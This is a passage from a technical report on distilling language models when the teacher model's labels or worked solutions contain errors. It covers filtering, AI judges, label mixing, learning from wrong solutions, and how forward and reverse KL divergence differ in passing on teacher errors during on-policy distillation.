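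The stable scores between 0% and 100% wrong answers have a similar problem. As the share of wrong answers rose, solutions written by a language model replaced those from the original datasets. If a student learns more easily from a model's solutions, that advantage could hide some of the harm from the errors.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, give reason to think so. They trained small models on three kinds of solution: correct ones written by people, and right-answer and wrong-answer ones written by a larger model. Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, has no human solutions. These are the results for a student with 2 billion parameters:

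| Task | Human solutions, correct | Model's solutions, wrong answer | Model's solutions, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | – | 16% | 36% |

The scores are the highest that each student reached during training. The two-point gap on MATH is small enough to be chance, but the 11-point gap on GSM8K is too large for that. Wording accounts for some of the advantage. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, the student's MATH score rose from 17% to 20%. A 9-billion-parameter student improved from 30% to 37%, three points more than it gained from the model's own solutions that reached the right answer.

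Chandra and colleagues also read ten wrong-answer and ten right-answer solutions from each of two teachers. Six of the first teacher's wrong-answer solutions and seven of the second's had only minor problems. Four of the first teacher's right-answer solutions and two of the second's were fundamentally flawed. Filtering this small sample by final answer would have removed the 13 solutions with only minor problems and kept the six that were fundamentally flawed.

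To see how the student coped with worse mistakes, the researchers asked the teacher for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them into the right-answer set:

| Share of completely flawed solutions | Student's accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The same model scored 12% before any of this training, so training it only on flawed solutions was worse than not training it. When 25% of the solutions were flawed, the student lost five points, more than a fifth of its accuracy. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the student tolerates this many errors, because it still matched one trained on human solutions, but a similar error rate did almost no harm in Toshniwal and colleagues' larger sets.

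Mistakes that carry forward into later steps are especially harmful. Havrilla and Iyer also changed numbers while the working was still in progress, so that later steps used the wrong values. The student failed on every task once the rate of such changes exceeded 50%, although it had added perfectly when 70% of digits were changed after the working was finished. The student can learn to ignore digits changed afterwards because the correct value usually appears again further down, whereas a mistake that carries forward keeps the correct value from ever reappearing.

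The newest experiment of this kind puts one mistake into each corrupted solution and carries it through the later steps. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) sorted a small model's real mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step, then wrote a program that inserted these mistakes into correct GSM8K solutions. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter student on 361 versions of the data and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Accuracy fell steadily from 43.6% with clean data to an average of 13.8% when every solution was corrupted, and it was almost zero in the worst version. A mistake in the first equation did more harm than one in the last.

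Misra and colleagues also tested errors in the working and the final answer separately. Correct working followed by a wrong answer did the most damage, and wrong working followed by the right answer did the least. Students trained on the first kind learned to finish correct working with a number that did not follow from it, which lowered their scores because the test marks only the final answer. He and colleagues found that wrong final answers hardly mattered, but the wrong solutions in their data at least ended with the result of their own reasoning.

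### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write much longer solutions, in which they try an approach, notice a problem and go back. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter student on about 4,600 such solutions from a preview version of QwQ. They then altered the solutions in different ways and averaged the student's accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks:

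| Training solutions | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% |
| Right final answers | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers only | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |

Training on wrong answers alone kept two thirds of the gain. The remaining gap is mostly a difference of three problems out of 30 on one benchmark, the 2024 AIME competition, so the true gap could easily be smaller or larger. Shuffling the steps without changing any sentence removed the whole gain.

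This agrees with the 2024 finding that a solution's final answer is a poor guide to how useful the solution is. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) reports that some long solutions with correct answers continue after reaching their conclusion, and that students can learn better if the extra text is cut, even though the answer stays the same.

### Why students tolerate wrong solutions

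One explanation is that the student mainly learns a format and a method, such as how to set out a problem, when to check a result and where to put the answer. Li and colleagues favour this view because they found that disordered steps did more harm than wrong numbers. In a more extreme case, Misra and colleagues further trained their fine-tuned students with reinforcement learning, in which a student tries each problem several times and training strengthens whatever led to the correct answer. Accuracy recovered to about 60% regardless of what data the student had been fine-tuned on.

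They then replaced the GSM8K solutions with as few as eight three-line examples, including false sums such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, students that started from eight false sums reached 69.3%, compared with 60.9% for eight correct sums, 60.7% for full correct solutions and 35.0% for no fine-tuning. False sums are unlikely to teach more than true ones, so some of these differences are probably chance. The large gap between a little fine-tuning and none is less likely to be. But reinforcement learning gave these students the correct answers to thousands of problems, so their recovery does not show that such errors are harmless when students are only fine-tuned.

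A second explanation is that the student learned its mathematics in earlier training. If the student learns mostly format from the solutions, this must be the case, because a format cannot teach mathematics to a model that knows none. Li and colleagues' student already solved 84.8% of the problems in MATH-500. By contrast, Chandra and colleagues' students could solve almost none of the Countdown puzzles beforehand without examples in the prompt, and right-answer solutions were about twice as useful to them as wrong-answer ones.

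Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, removed earlier knowledge altogether. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed up to 15 operations, and tested them on problems that needed up to 23. Every training example ended in the correct answer, and only the working before it differed:

| Working in the training examples | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
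|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from a different problem | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Working taken from a different problem is perfectly formatted, but it helped these students less than no working. On the harder problems, they did about as well as a program that always answers zero, which scores around 15%. They scored 81.7% on familiar problems, mostly by solving the short ones. A test on problems like those in the training data can therefore make bad solutions look nearly harmless.

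In contrast, the earlier study *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports that models trained on reasoning steps unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar tasks. The results may differ because the two studies used different tasks, but nobody has yet reconciled them.

The third explanation is that mistakes vary while correct steps recur, so the student learns the correct steps. This can also help students with no earlier training in mathematics, and Puduppully and colleagues' students did cope with a little scrambling. The clearest evidence is the collapse in Li and colleagues' experiment when the share of digits replaced rose from 70% to 100%. At 70%, the right digit still appears 37% of the time, because a random replacement is sometimes correct, and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. At 100%, every digit is equally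 likely. The student knew plenty of mathematics before this training, yet its score fell from 56.7% to 2.7% once the correct numbers stopped recurring.

### Mistakes that repeat

Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics, with mistakes scattered over many kinds of problem. A real teacher's mistakes may instead be concentrated in one topic. Suppose the bank's teacher always uses simple interest where it should use compound interest, so it calculates that the customer owes $1,200 after two years instead of $1,210. If such solutions made up 5% of the training data, the bank could not tell from the limits above whether the student would learn the wrong rule.

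Misra and colleagues come closest to testing this, because each version of their data contains only one type of mistake. In one version the program always swaps addition with subtraction and multiplication with division, and in another it inserts a random number between 1 and 1,000. Accuracy fell with all six types, but most slowly with the random numbers, as one would expect if varied mistakes are easier to ignore. However, each type was spread over the whole dataset rather than confined to one topic.

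An experiment that separated the explanations would need two training sets from the same teacher, with equal numbers of wrong steps. In one set the mistakes would vary. In the other, every compound-interest problem would have the simple-interest mistake. Two students would train on each set, one with earlier mathematical training and one without, and the researchers would test all four on new compound-interest problems. The explanations predict different results:

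| Student and mistakes | If earlier knowledge protects the student | If recurring correct steps protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training, varied mistakes | Little loss | Little loss |
| Earlier training, one repeated mistake | Little loss | Learns the wrong rule |
| No earlier training, varied mistakes | Large loss | Little loss |
| No earlier training, one repeated mistake | Learns the wrong rule | Learns the wrong rule |

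Another group, trained only on short examples of the format, would show how much the content of the solutions helps a student that already knows the mathematics.

None of these studies ran all four combinations. The best evidence for the bank's situation, a pretrained student and a repeated mistake, comes from outside mathematics. Badanin's chess students were pretrained language models, and their teacher's false claims were mostly systematic. The students repeated such claims about as often as the teacher did, even after training on three million sets of descriptions.

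## Does checking or correcting the labels make a better student?

Checking usually makes the labels more accurate, but it often doesn't improve the student. A check also throws out correct solutions, many of them to the hardest problems. Filtering has improved the student where the check reliably caught a mistake that the teacher kept repeating. Improving the teacher and having it relabel everything can help more than deleting or replacing individual labels.

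### The arithmetic of a filter

Filtering means removing training examples that a check marks as probably wrong. Suppose the bank's teacher writes 10,000 solutions to loan questions and 20% are wrong. A filter removes 60% of the wrong solutions and 10% of the right ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| Removed | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 | – |
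| After filtering | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 | 10% |

The error rate has halved, but a fifth of the data is gone, and 40% of what the filter removed was correct. In general, if a share e of the solutions is wrong and the filter removes a share c of the wrong ones and d of the right ones, the new error rate is

e(1 − c) / (e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − d))

The same filter is more wasteful on better data. If only 2% of the solutions were wrong, it would remove 120 wrong ones and 980 right ones.

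Whether it is worth losing some right examples to remove wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong example does. For random errors between two categories, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. By that measure, 10,000 labels with 20% errors are as useful as 3,600 perfect ones, and 8,000 with 10% errors are as useful as 5,120, so the filter helps. Worked solutions are different because most steps in a wrong one may be right. As a rough guide, removing 1,200 wrong solutions along with 800 right ones helps only if a wrong solution does at least two thirds as much harm as a right one does good. In several of the experiments on wrong solutions, training on them did some good.

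This calculation also assumes that all correct solutions are equally useful. But most checks rely on signs of correctness that are weaker on hard problems, where the teacher's answers vary more and a judge makes more mistakes. The fifth of correct solutions that is lost therefore often comes from the hardest problems.

### What each check catches and misses

The simplest check compares the final answer with a known one, so it misses wrong reasoning that leads to a right answer. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) read a GPT-3 model's solutions to multiple-choice questions about dates. Of the solutions with the right answer, 28% contained wrong or misleading reasoning.

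Answer matching can also reject correct solutions, because the program may fail to find the answer in the text or to recognise that 0.5 equals 1/2. Guha and colleagues trained one student on 114,000 solutions that an AI judge had accepted, and another on the 83,000 that passed Math-Verify, a program for extracting and comparing mathematical answers. When Math-Verify also scored the students on MATH-500, the first got 89.0% and the second 82.2%. When a different program scored the second student, it got only 55.0%. Since the score can depend so much on the program, a filter built on either one may discard many good solutions.

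A majority vote among the teacher's answers, as in the court-opinion experiment, needs no answer key. It catches random errors but misses systematic ones, and it discards problems on which no answer gets a majority.

An AI judge can read both the reasoning and the answer, but it also makes mistakes. In one of Guha and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 mathematics solutions, and each filter selected 31,600 of them for training. A student trained on solutions that a GPT model had verified averaged 61.4% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a student trained on a random half averaged 64.8%. Since the two sets were the same size, the judge must have chosen less useful solutions. Toshniwal and colleagues also gained nothing from AI judges.

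For programming, a model can write unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and check its output. They catch code that crashes or gives the wrong result on the cases tested. An easy test passes bad code, however, and a mistaken test rejects good code. Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a test for every Python solution in a pool of 45,000 examples. They then trained one student on 16,000 examples from the filtered pool and another on 16,000 chosen at random:

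| Programming benchmark | Filtered by AI-written tests | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 36.0 | 38.5 |
| CodeElo | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| CodeForces | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The random sample did better on all three. The differences are small, but they give no sign that the tests helped.

### Cleaner data or more data

Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *FLAMES*, separated the effect of cleaner data from the effect of less data. They had one model invent 150,000 mathematics problems and another solve each of them three times. They then applied six rules for choosing problems and solutions, and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on each result. In a second round they cut every set to 45,000 problems, the size of the smallest. The scores are averages over GSM8K and MATH:

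| Rule | Problems kept | Score, all kept problems | Score, 45,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if all three answers agree | 45,000 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Keep if an AI judge calls the problem solvable, use the first solution | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| Same, but use the solution a grading model scores highest | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| Keep if at least two answers agree | 90,000 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Keep everything, use the first solution | 150,000 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
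| Keep everything, use the majority answer where there is one | 150,000 | 73.7 | 69.8 |

Students trained on problems selected by the strictest rule did no better than students trained on the same number of unfiltered problems. When each rule kept all the problems it accepted, students trained on more problems did better.

The last row adds 60,000 problems to the 90,000 on which at least two of the three answers agreed. On each added problem, no two answers matched, so at most one could be right. The researchers used the first answer, which would be right at most a third of the time. Unless their program often failed to recognise matching answers, at least 40,000 of the added solutions were wrong. The student still improved from 72.0 to 73.7.

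The AI judge was poor at identifying solvable problems. When Seegmiller and colleagues tried it on real problems from the MATH test, all of which have solutions, it rejected 30% of them, including about half of the hardest.

The last two rows are the most useful comparison for the bank, because both keep every problem. Using the majority answer instead of the first solution corrects some labels. The average rose by 0.7 points, but the whole gain came from GSM8K, and the score on MATH fell slightly. Each rule had only one training run, so this is weak evidence that the correction helped.

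Human checking involves the same trade-off. Ho and colleagues trained some students on all the solutions with right answers, and others on only those whose reasoning a person had also approved. The first group did 5% to 11% better. When the researchers cut the first set to the size of the second, the students trained on approved solutions did 5% to 8% better. Better reasoning helped, but not enough to make up for the lost examples. The task had only 258 training questions, so each lost example mattered more.

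A larger student may benefit from checking when a smaller one does not. Guha and colleagues had originally checked their 114,000 solutions with answer matching and unit tests. They later trained students on the unchecked version as well:

| Student | Checked data | Unchecked data |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 64.5 | 62.1 |

One possible explanation is that the larger student had already learned more and needed fewer examples, so losing some did it less harm. But checking changed the size of the dataset as well as its error rate, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The results by subject also make it doubtful that wrong labels caused the differences. For both students, the largest gap was in science (5.0 points for the smaller one and 3.2 for the larger), yet the researchers had not checked the science solutions. Some of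 the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

### A filter that worked

Filtering clearly reduced errors in the chess project, where the student had copied its teacher's false claims. Badanin retrained it on only the 80% of the teacher's sets in which none of the five descriptions failed the automatic check. The new student made false claims in 0.5% of its descriptions, compared with 4.7% for the teacher.

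This filter discarded more than two million acceptable descriptions to remove about 700,000 false ones, which was wasteful by the arithmetic above, but the 2.4 million sets that remained were plenty for the task. The check was also more reliable than an AI judge because it compared each claim with facts a program had measured from the game. The same few kinds of false claim kept recurring, so the student would have learned them if they had stayed in.

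The clean student then wrote descriptions for the remaining games and replaced all the descriptions written by the second teacher, Apertus. Whenever a description failed the same check, the student wrote it again. After five rounds, 4,868 of about 150 million descriptions still failed.

These figures probably overstate the improvement, because Badanin used the same check to choose the training data and to measure the result. The check covers only five kinds of claim, so the student could still invent other events. That seems to have happened when Badanin tried to salvage Apertus's work by adding the 42% of its sets that passed to Gemma's descriptions. The student's claims did not become measurably more accurate, which Badanin attributes to other inventions by Apertus that the check missed.

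### Correcting the teacher instead of its labels

An expert can correct labels one at a time, or the developer can use the expert's labels to improve the teacher. *Accelerating interatomic potential development through student-driven exploration and reliability-aware distillation* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in materials science, using models that predict the forces between atoms. Ground truth comes from density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical calculation that is too slow to run on every arrangement of atoms.

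A teacher trained on ten reference calculations for crystalline aluminium oxide made much larger errors on 60 arrangements from the liquid and glassy forms, which it had not seen. Students trained on its labels for all 70 arrangements did clearly worse than students trained on 70 reference calculations.

They then added ten reference calculations, all on the unfamiliar arrangements. When they replaced the teacher's labels for those ten and kept the other 60, the student's average error was still about 7.5% above that of a student trained on 70 reference calculations. When they instead used the ten calculations to retrain the teacher, which then relabelled all 70 arrangements, the gap shrank to 0.2%. Replacing labels corrected only those ten examples, while the retrained teacher also gave better labels for the 50 new arrangements without reference calculations. A student trained only on the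 20 reference calculations did worse, so the teacher's labels still helped.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether agreement between teachers could identify good labels. They trained four versions of the teacher from the same starting model and accepted a label if the four nearly agreed. Under the strictest threshold, fewer than 1% of the accepted labels had large errors on familiar arrangements, but 27.8% did on unfamiliar ones, because the four versions often made similar errors. A better check measured how far each arrangement was from the teacher's training data and selected the least familiar ones for calculation. After the teacher was trained on ten of these, about 6% of the labels accepted by this check had large errors, and students trained on the accepted labels did about as well as those trained on reference values.

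The bank may be unable to retrain its teacher, particularly if it rents a large model from another company. It can still rewrite the instructions or add corrected examples to the prompt, then relabel all the messages. Tai and Li's corrected instructions, for example, reduced errors on new documents. Ten examples may not improve a language model's labels as much as they improved these predictions of physical forces, so the bank should audit the new labels too.

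### Training that allows for wrong labels

Developers can also keep every label but change the training so that the student is less likely to copy the wrong ones. Kontonis, Iliopoulos and colleagues do this in *SLaM* (2023) with a method called Student-Label Mixing. It assumes that the teacher makes more errors when its confidence is low, and developers can measure that confidence.

First, an expert labels a small set of examples, 500 in most of the experiments. For each one, the developer records whether the teacher's top answer was right and the teacher's margin, the gap between its two highest probabilities. Isotonic regression then fits a curve of accuracy against margin that can only stay level or rise as the margin grows. The developer uses this curve to estimate the accuracy α of every other label. The developer also chooses k so that the right answer is nearly always among the teacher's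 k most probable labels.

During training, the method adds the teacher's expected errors to the student's prediction before comparing it with the teacher's label. If the student gives label j a probability of fⱼ, and j is among the teacher's top k, the mixed probability is

α × fⱼ + (1 − α) × (1 − fⱼ) / (k − 1)

The training penalty depends on this mixed probability. In use, the student gives its own prediction without the mixing.

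Suppose the teacher labels a message "fraud" with an estimated accuracy of 0.7, and the student gives "fraud" a probability of 1%. In ordinary training, the penalty would be −ln(0.01), or 4.6. With two categories, the mixed probability is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.30, which reduces the penalty to 1.2. The student can therefore keep giving "fraud" a low probability if similar messages support it. Kontonis and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a student that is always right minimises the mixed penalty, provided that the estimates are correct and the teacher's errors fall at random among its top k labels.

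The gains were largest for the worst teachers. In these image tests, the researchers varied the teacher's accuracy by changing how many true labels it had trained on:

| Task | Teacher | Ordinary student | Student with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% of images with true labels | 39.5% | 41.7% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of images with true labels | 61.3% | 63.5% | 66.8% |
| ImageNet, 30% of images with true labels | 67.9% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
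| CelebA (male or female), 5% of images with true labels | 91.3% | 93.4% | 94.1% |

The bank's teacher is about as accurate as the one in the last row, where mixing added less than a point. Mixing would not help with Teacher B's pending transfers. If Teacher B is as confident about those messages as about the rest, the curve gives them all an accuracy of about 0.9. The student then trains on thousands of labels that seem fairly reliable, and nothing in the data contradicts the wrong ones.

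### Wrong solutions as examples of what not to do

A developer with an answer key can also use wrong solutions as negative examples. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the student sees a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, and training raises the probability of the right one relative to the wrong one. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) found that adding problems to this kind of training brought little further improvement, probably because DPO treats the whole wrong solution as bad. In the loan example, it would discourage the correct line 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100 along with the mistake that follows.

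Setlur and colleagues therefore had the student finish the solution many times from different points to find the first step from which it usually failed to recover. They trained it specifically to avoid that step. This improved the student as much as having about eight times as many correct solutions. This training also helped the student unlearn irrelevant or wrong steps it had picked up from solutions with right answers.

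The negative examples in that study were the student's own mistakes, and the researchers assumed the answers from GPT-4 and Gemini were correct. If a teacher's answer were wrong, a correct attempt by the student would count as a negative example, and training would push the student away from it.

Later work used the teacher's mistakes instead. Training a teacher with reinforcement learning produces many right and wrong attempts at each problem, which developers usually discard. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) trained students on these attempts. DPO on random pairs of right and wrong attempts worked well for some students and failed for others. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model barely improved, apparently because the teacher's solutions were too different from what it would write.

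The researchers got steadier results by training the student in two stages. The student first imitated correct solutions to problems that the teacher always solved, then learned from pairs of right and wrong solutions to problems that the teacher sometimes solved. Adding the first stage raised the Gemma student's score on MATH-500 from 4.3% to 17.1%. Averaged over all students, the two-stage method came within 0.4 points of ordinary distillation in mathematics and was 0.9 points ahead in programming. Its main benefit was that the teacher did not have to write new solutions. The method did not reproduce the eightfold gain of 2024, but the two results do not conflict because Tiwari and colleagues compared whole solutions instead of single steps.

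### Spending a small budget of expert labels

Suppose the bank can pay its expert to label 500 of the 10,000 messages. Almost any use of the expert's labels would be better than just replacing the teacher's labels on 500 random messages, which would correct about 50 errors and reduce the error rate from 10% to 9.5%.

It should first set aside about 250 randomly chosen messages as a test set and never train on them. If a student is about 90% accurate, the margin of error is nearly four points, so the test can detect serious damage from a filter but can't distinguish between two filters that differ by a point.

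The bank should use the next 100 labels for a random audit and read the results closely. With Teacher B, about ten of them would be pending transfers labelled "failed transfer", a pattern the bank would easily notice. The bank could then clarify the instructions, add a few of these messages to the prompt as examples, and have the teacher relabel everything. If that worked, it could correct up to 1,000 errors. With Teacher A, the errors would show no pattern, and asking the teacher several times would be cheaper than using the expert.

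The remaining 150 labels are best used on messages unlike those already audited or on which models disagree, since these are more likely to reveal a new kind of error. The bank should exclude these labels from its estimate of the overall error rate.

If the teacher still confuses the two categories after all this, the expert would have to sort the messages labelled "failed transfer" by hand, at least until there were enough correct examples to train on. The bank should not delete these messages, because the student would then have no correct examples of a pending transfer.

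## Which errors pass on when the teacher grades the student's own answers?

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own answers token by token. Whether the student picks up a particular teacher error depends largely on the formula that compares the two models and on how often the student already makes that error. With one common formula, an error that appeared in a fifth of the teachers' outputs barely passed to their students, at least in short training runs. But the method can also introduce new errors into the teacher's scores, because the teacher has to judge text that contains the student's mistakes.

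### How on-policy distillation works

On-policy distillation gives the student practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which its teacher's text rarely contains. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a simple version:

1. The student writes an answer, sampling each token from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given each token, based on the text before it.
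3. Each token receives a score, ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable. The student then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The teacher only reads the student's answers, which takes much less compute than writing its own. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the Qwen team in which on-policy distillation raised a student's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920. According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, developers of models including Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 report using the method or a close variant.

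### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Suppose the bank wants a student that lists a customer's last eight payments. After the seventh payment, a model can either continue the list or end it too early. The teacher ends it too early 20% of the time and the student 0.1% of the time.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It has two directions. If T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to option v, then

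forward KL = Σᵥ T(v) ln(T(v)/S(v))

reverse KL = Σᵥ S(v) ln(S(v)/T(v))

For the bank's list, these come to

forward KL = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.001) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.999) = 0.88

reverse KL = 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.2) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.8) = 0.22

Forward KL weights each option by how often the teacher chooses it, while reverse KL uses how often the student does, so the 200-fold difference over closing the list adds a lot to forward KL but little to reverse KL. The token scores in the steps above, averaged over the student's choices, equal the negative of the reverse KL.

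Both measures are zero only when the student also closes the list 20% of the time, so with enough training the student could learn the error from either. They differ in how strongly they push the student toward the error at the start. Under reverse KL, the student receives the large positive score for closing the list, ln(0.2/0.001) or 5.3, only when it does so, which happens once in 1,000 lists. The other 999 times, it receives −0.22 for continuing. This hardly changes the student's behavior, because a score has little effect on a choice the student is almost certain to make.

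If p is the student's probability of closing the list and q is the teacher's, the push on the student's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is proportional to

forward KL: 2(q − p)

reverse KL: 2p(1 − p) × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

With q at 20%, this gives:

| Student's probability of closing early | Push under reverse KL | Push under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.400 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.398 |
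| 1% | 0.064 | 0.380 |
| 10% | 0.146 | 0.200 |

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) derive the same property for a full vocabulary. The reverse-KL push towards a token vanishes as the student's probability for it approaches zero, even if the teacher gives it a high probability.

### Teachers that end a list too early

Li and colleagues tested this prediction in *ErrOPD* with the teachers that sometimes end a list of eight items after the seventh. The task was to score eight shop products or product reviews and return the scores as a list. Before distillation, the students closed the list early in at most one of 808 samples. The researchers trained each student for 42 steps of 128 prompts with forward or reverse KL and kept everything else the same. The last three columns give the rise in the student's error rate, in percentage points:

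| Student | Teacher's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Fine-tuning on the teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
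| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

Students trained with ordinary fine-tuning copied the error at about the teacher's rate. They had a different starting point and trained for 71 steps, so the last column is not an exact comparison. But when a Qwen3 student trained on the teacher's text with the same starting point, learning rate and number of steps (42), its error rate still rose by 10 points.

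Reverse KL did train the students. On Qwen3, it brought the student closer to its teacher than forward KL did on the tokens that gave the scores, but it left the decision to close the list almost unchanged.

The contrast between forward and reverse KL held even for a teacher that closed early in 78% of its samples. Forward KL raised the student's error rate by 63 percentage points, while students trained with reverse KL never made the error in 800 samples per run. The teacher's error was frequent enough to be systematic, so a majority vote over its answers would have kept it.

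The same split appeared for a repeated item and for two errors in database queries. However, forward KL did not always pass on the whole error. One teacher sometimes added a fixed sentence after a query. Forward KL taught its students the first wrong choice, which was to keep writing after the query. They did this in 25% of samples, more often than the teacher's 14%, but none of them wrote the teacher's sentence.

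### Changing the push at a single decision

Forward and reverse KL differ in more than the size of their push at one token, so the results above do not prove that the size is responsible. Li and colleagues therefore changed only that. They trained students with reverse KL as before, but whenever a student reached the decision after the seventh item, they rescaled the gradient there. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change that training makes. They kept its direction and gave it the size it would have had under forward KL. They also did the opposite, shrinking forward KL's gradient at that decision to the size of reverse KL's. All of these runs compared the models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, so chance in sampling a token could not explain the results:

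| Training | Early closes, Qwen3 | Early closes, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.05% | 0% |
| Reverse KL with forward KL's size at the decision | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Forward KL | 17.1% | 20.5% |
| Forward KL with reverse KL's size at the decision | 8.8% | 0% |

In both pairs of models, the size of the update at one decision was enough to pass on the error. On Qwen3, shrinking that update only halved the transfer, because updates at other tokens also shifted the decision.

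Reverse KL's margin of safety was small. Tripling its push at the decision raised the Qwen3 student's error rate by 7.2 points, and mixing 5% forward KL into the training raised it by 9.6 points. This may matter for methods that combine the two directions. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues), for example, adds a forward-KL term because reverse KL makes the student's outputs less varied. *ErrOPD* did not test that method, but its results suggest that the added term could pass rare teacher errors on to the student.

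### When reverse KL does pass the error on

Reverse KL can delay an error without preventing it. When Li and colleagues trained eight Qwen3 students for 210 steps instead of 42, three reached about the teacher's error rate, and the other five never made the error in more than one of 800 samples. On the same task, two of eight Olmo students and one of 24 Llama students acquired the error. The formula for the push wrongly implied that no Qwen3 student would acquire the error within 210 steps. It treats each decision separately, but in a real network every update changes parameters that many decisions share.

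A student that already makes the error, even very rarely, can come to make it much more often within 42 steps. When a Qwen3 student started with an error rate of 0.05%, the rate rose by only 1 percentage point, but when it started at 0.11%, the rate rose by nearly 12. For the Qwen3.5 student with 4 billion parameters, the change from a small rise to a large one came at a starting rate between 0.09% and 0.33%. The bank could easily miss rates this low, because it would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of an error that occurs in 0.1% of samples.

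On-policy distillation usually comes after fine-tuning on text from a stronger model. Thinking Machines Lab trains its students in this order, and points out that reverse KL works within what the student can already produce. If the same teacher wrote the fine-tuning text, the student may already make the teacher's errors when the scoring starts, and reverse KL would then do little to prevent them.

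A student that learns a common behaviour from its teacher can also pick up a rare one. In another test, a Qwen3 student often ran past the end of the list but never closed it early. Training with reverse KL corrected the overrun by making the student more likely to close the list, but it also raised the rate of early closing by 9 points. When the teacher always closed the list in the right place, the student stopped overrunning and did not start closing early.

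These experiments all involve single decisions and little training. In a mathematics run with about 57 times the training budget, the student adopted many of its teacher's phrases that had not appeared in 1,024 of its own earlier samples. Most of these phrases were new combinations of words it already used, so they may have been easier to pick up than the early close. *ErrOPD* also leaves open whether reverse KL delays useful behaviours that a student lacks, and nothing in the formula suggests that it would delay only errors.

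### Testing on sampled outputs

Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token. If a student closes a list early 20% of the time, closing early is never its most probable choice, so a greedy test shows a perfect list. After forward-KL training, 99.7% of the Qwen3 student's greedy outputs were valid lists, although 13.4% of its sampled outputs closed early. Greedy tests partly revealed the problem in Llama and Olmo, where the share of valid lists fell to between 89% and 94%, when the highest possible was 95.3%.

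If the bank also runs its student greedily, this may not matter, since a low temperature also removes most random errors in use. If the bank samples instead, it should test the student at the temperature it will use. One sample for each of many messages is enough to estimate the overall error rate. Li and colleagues took four samples for each of about 200 test prompts.

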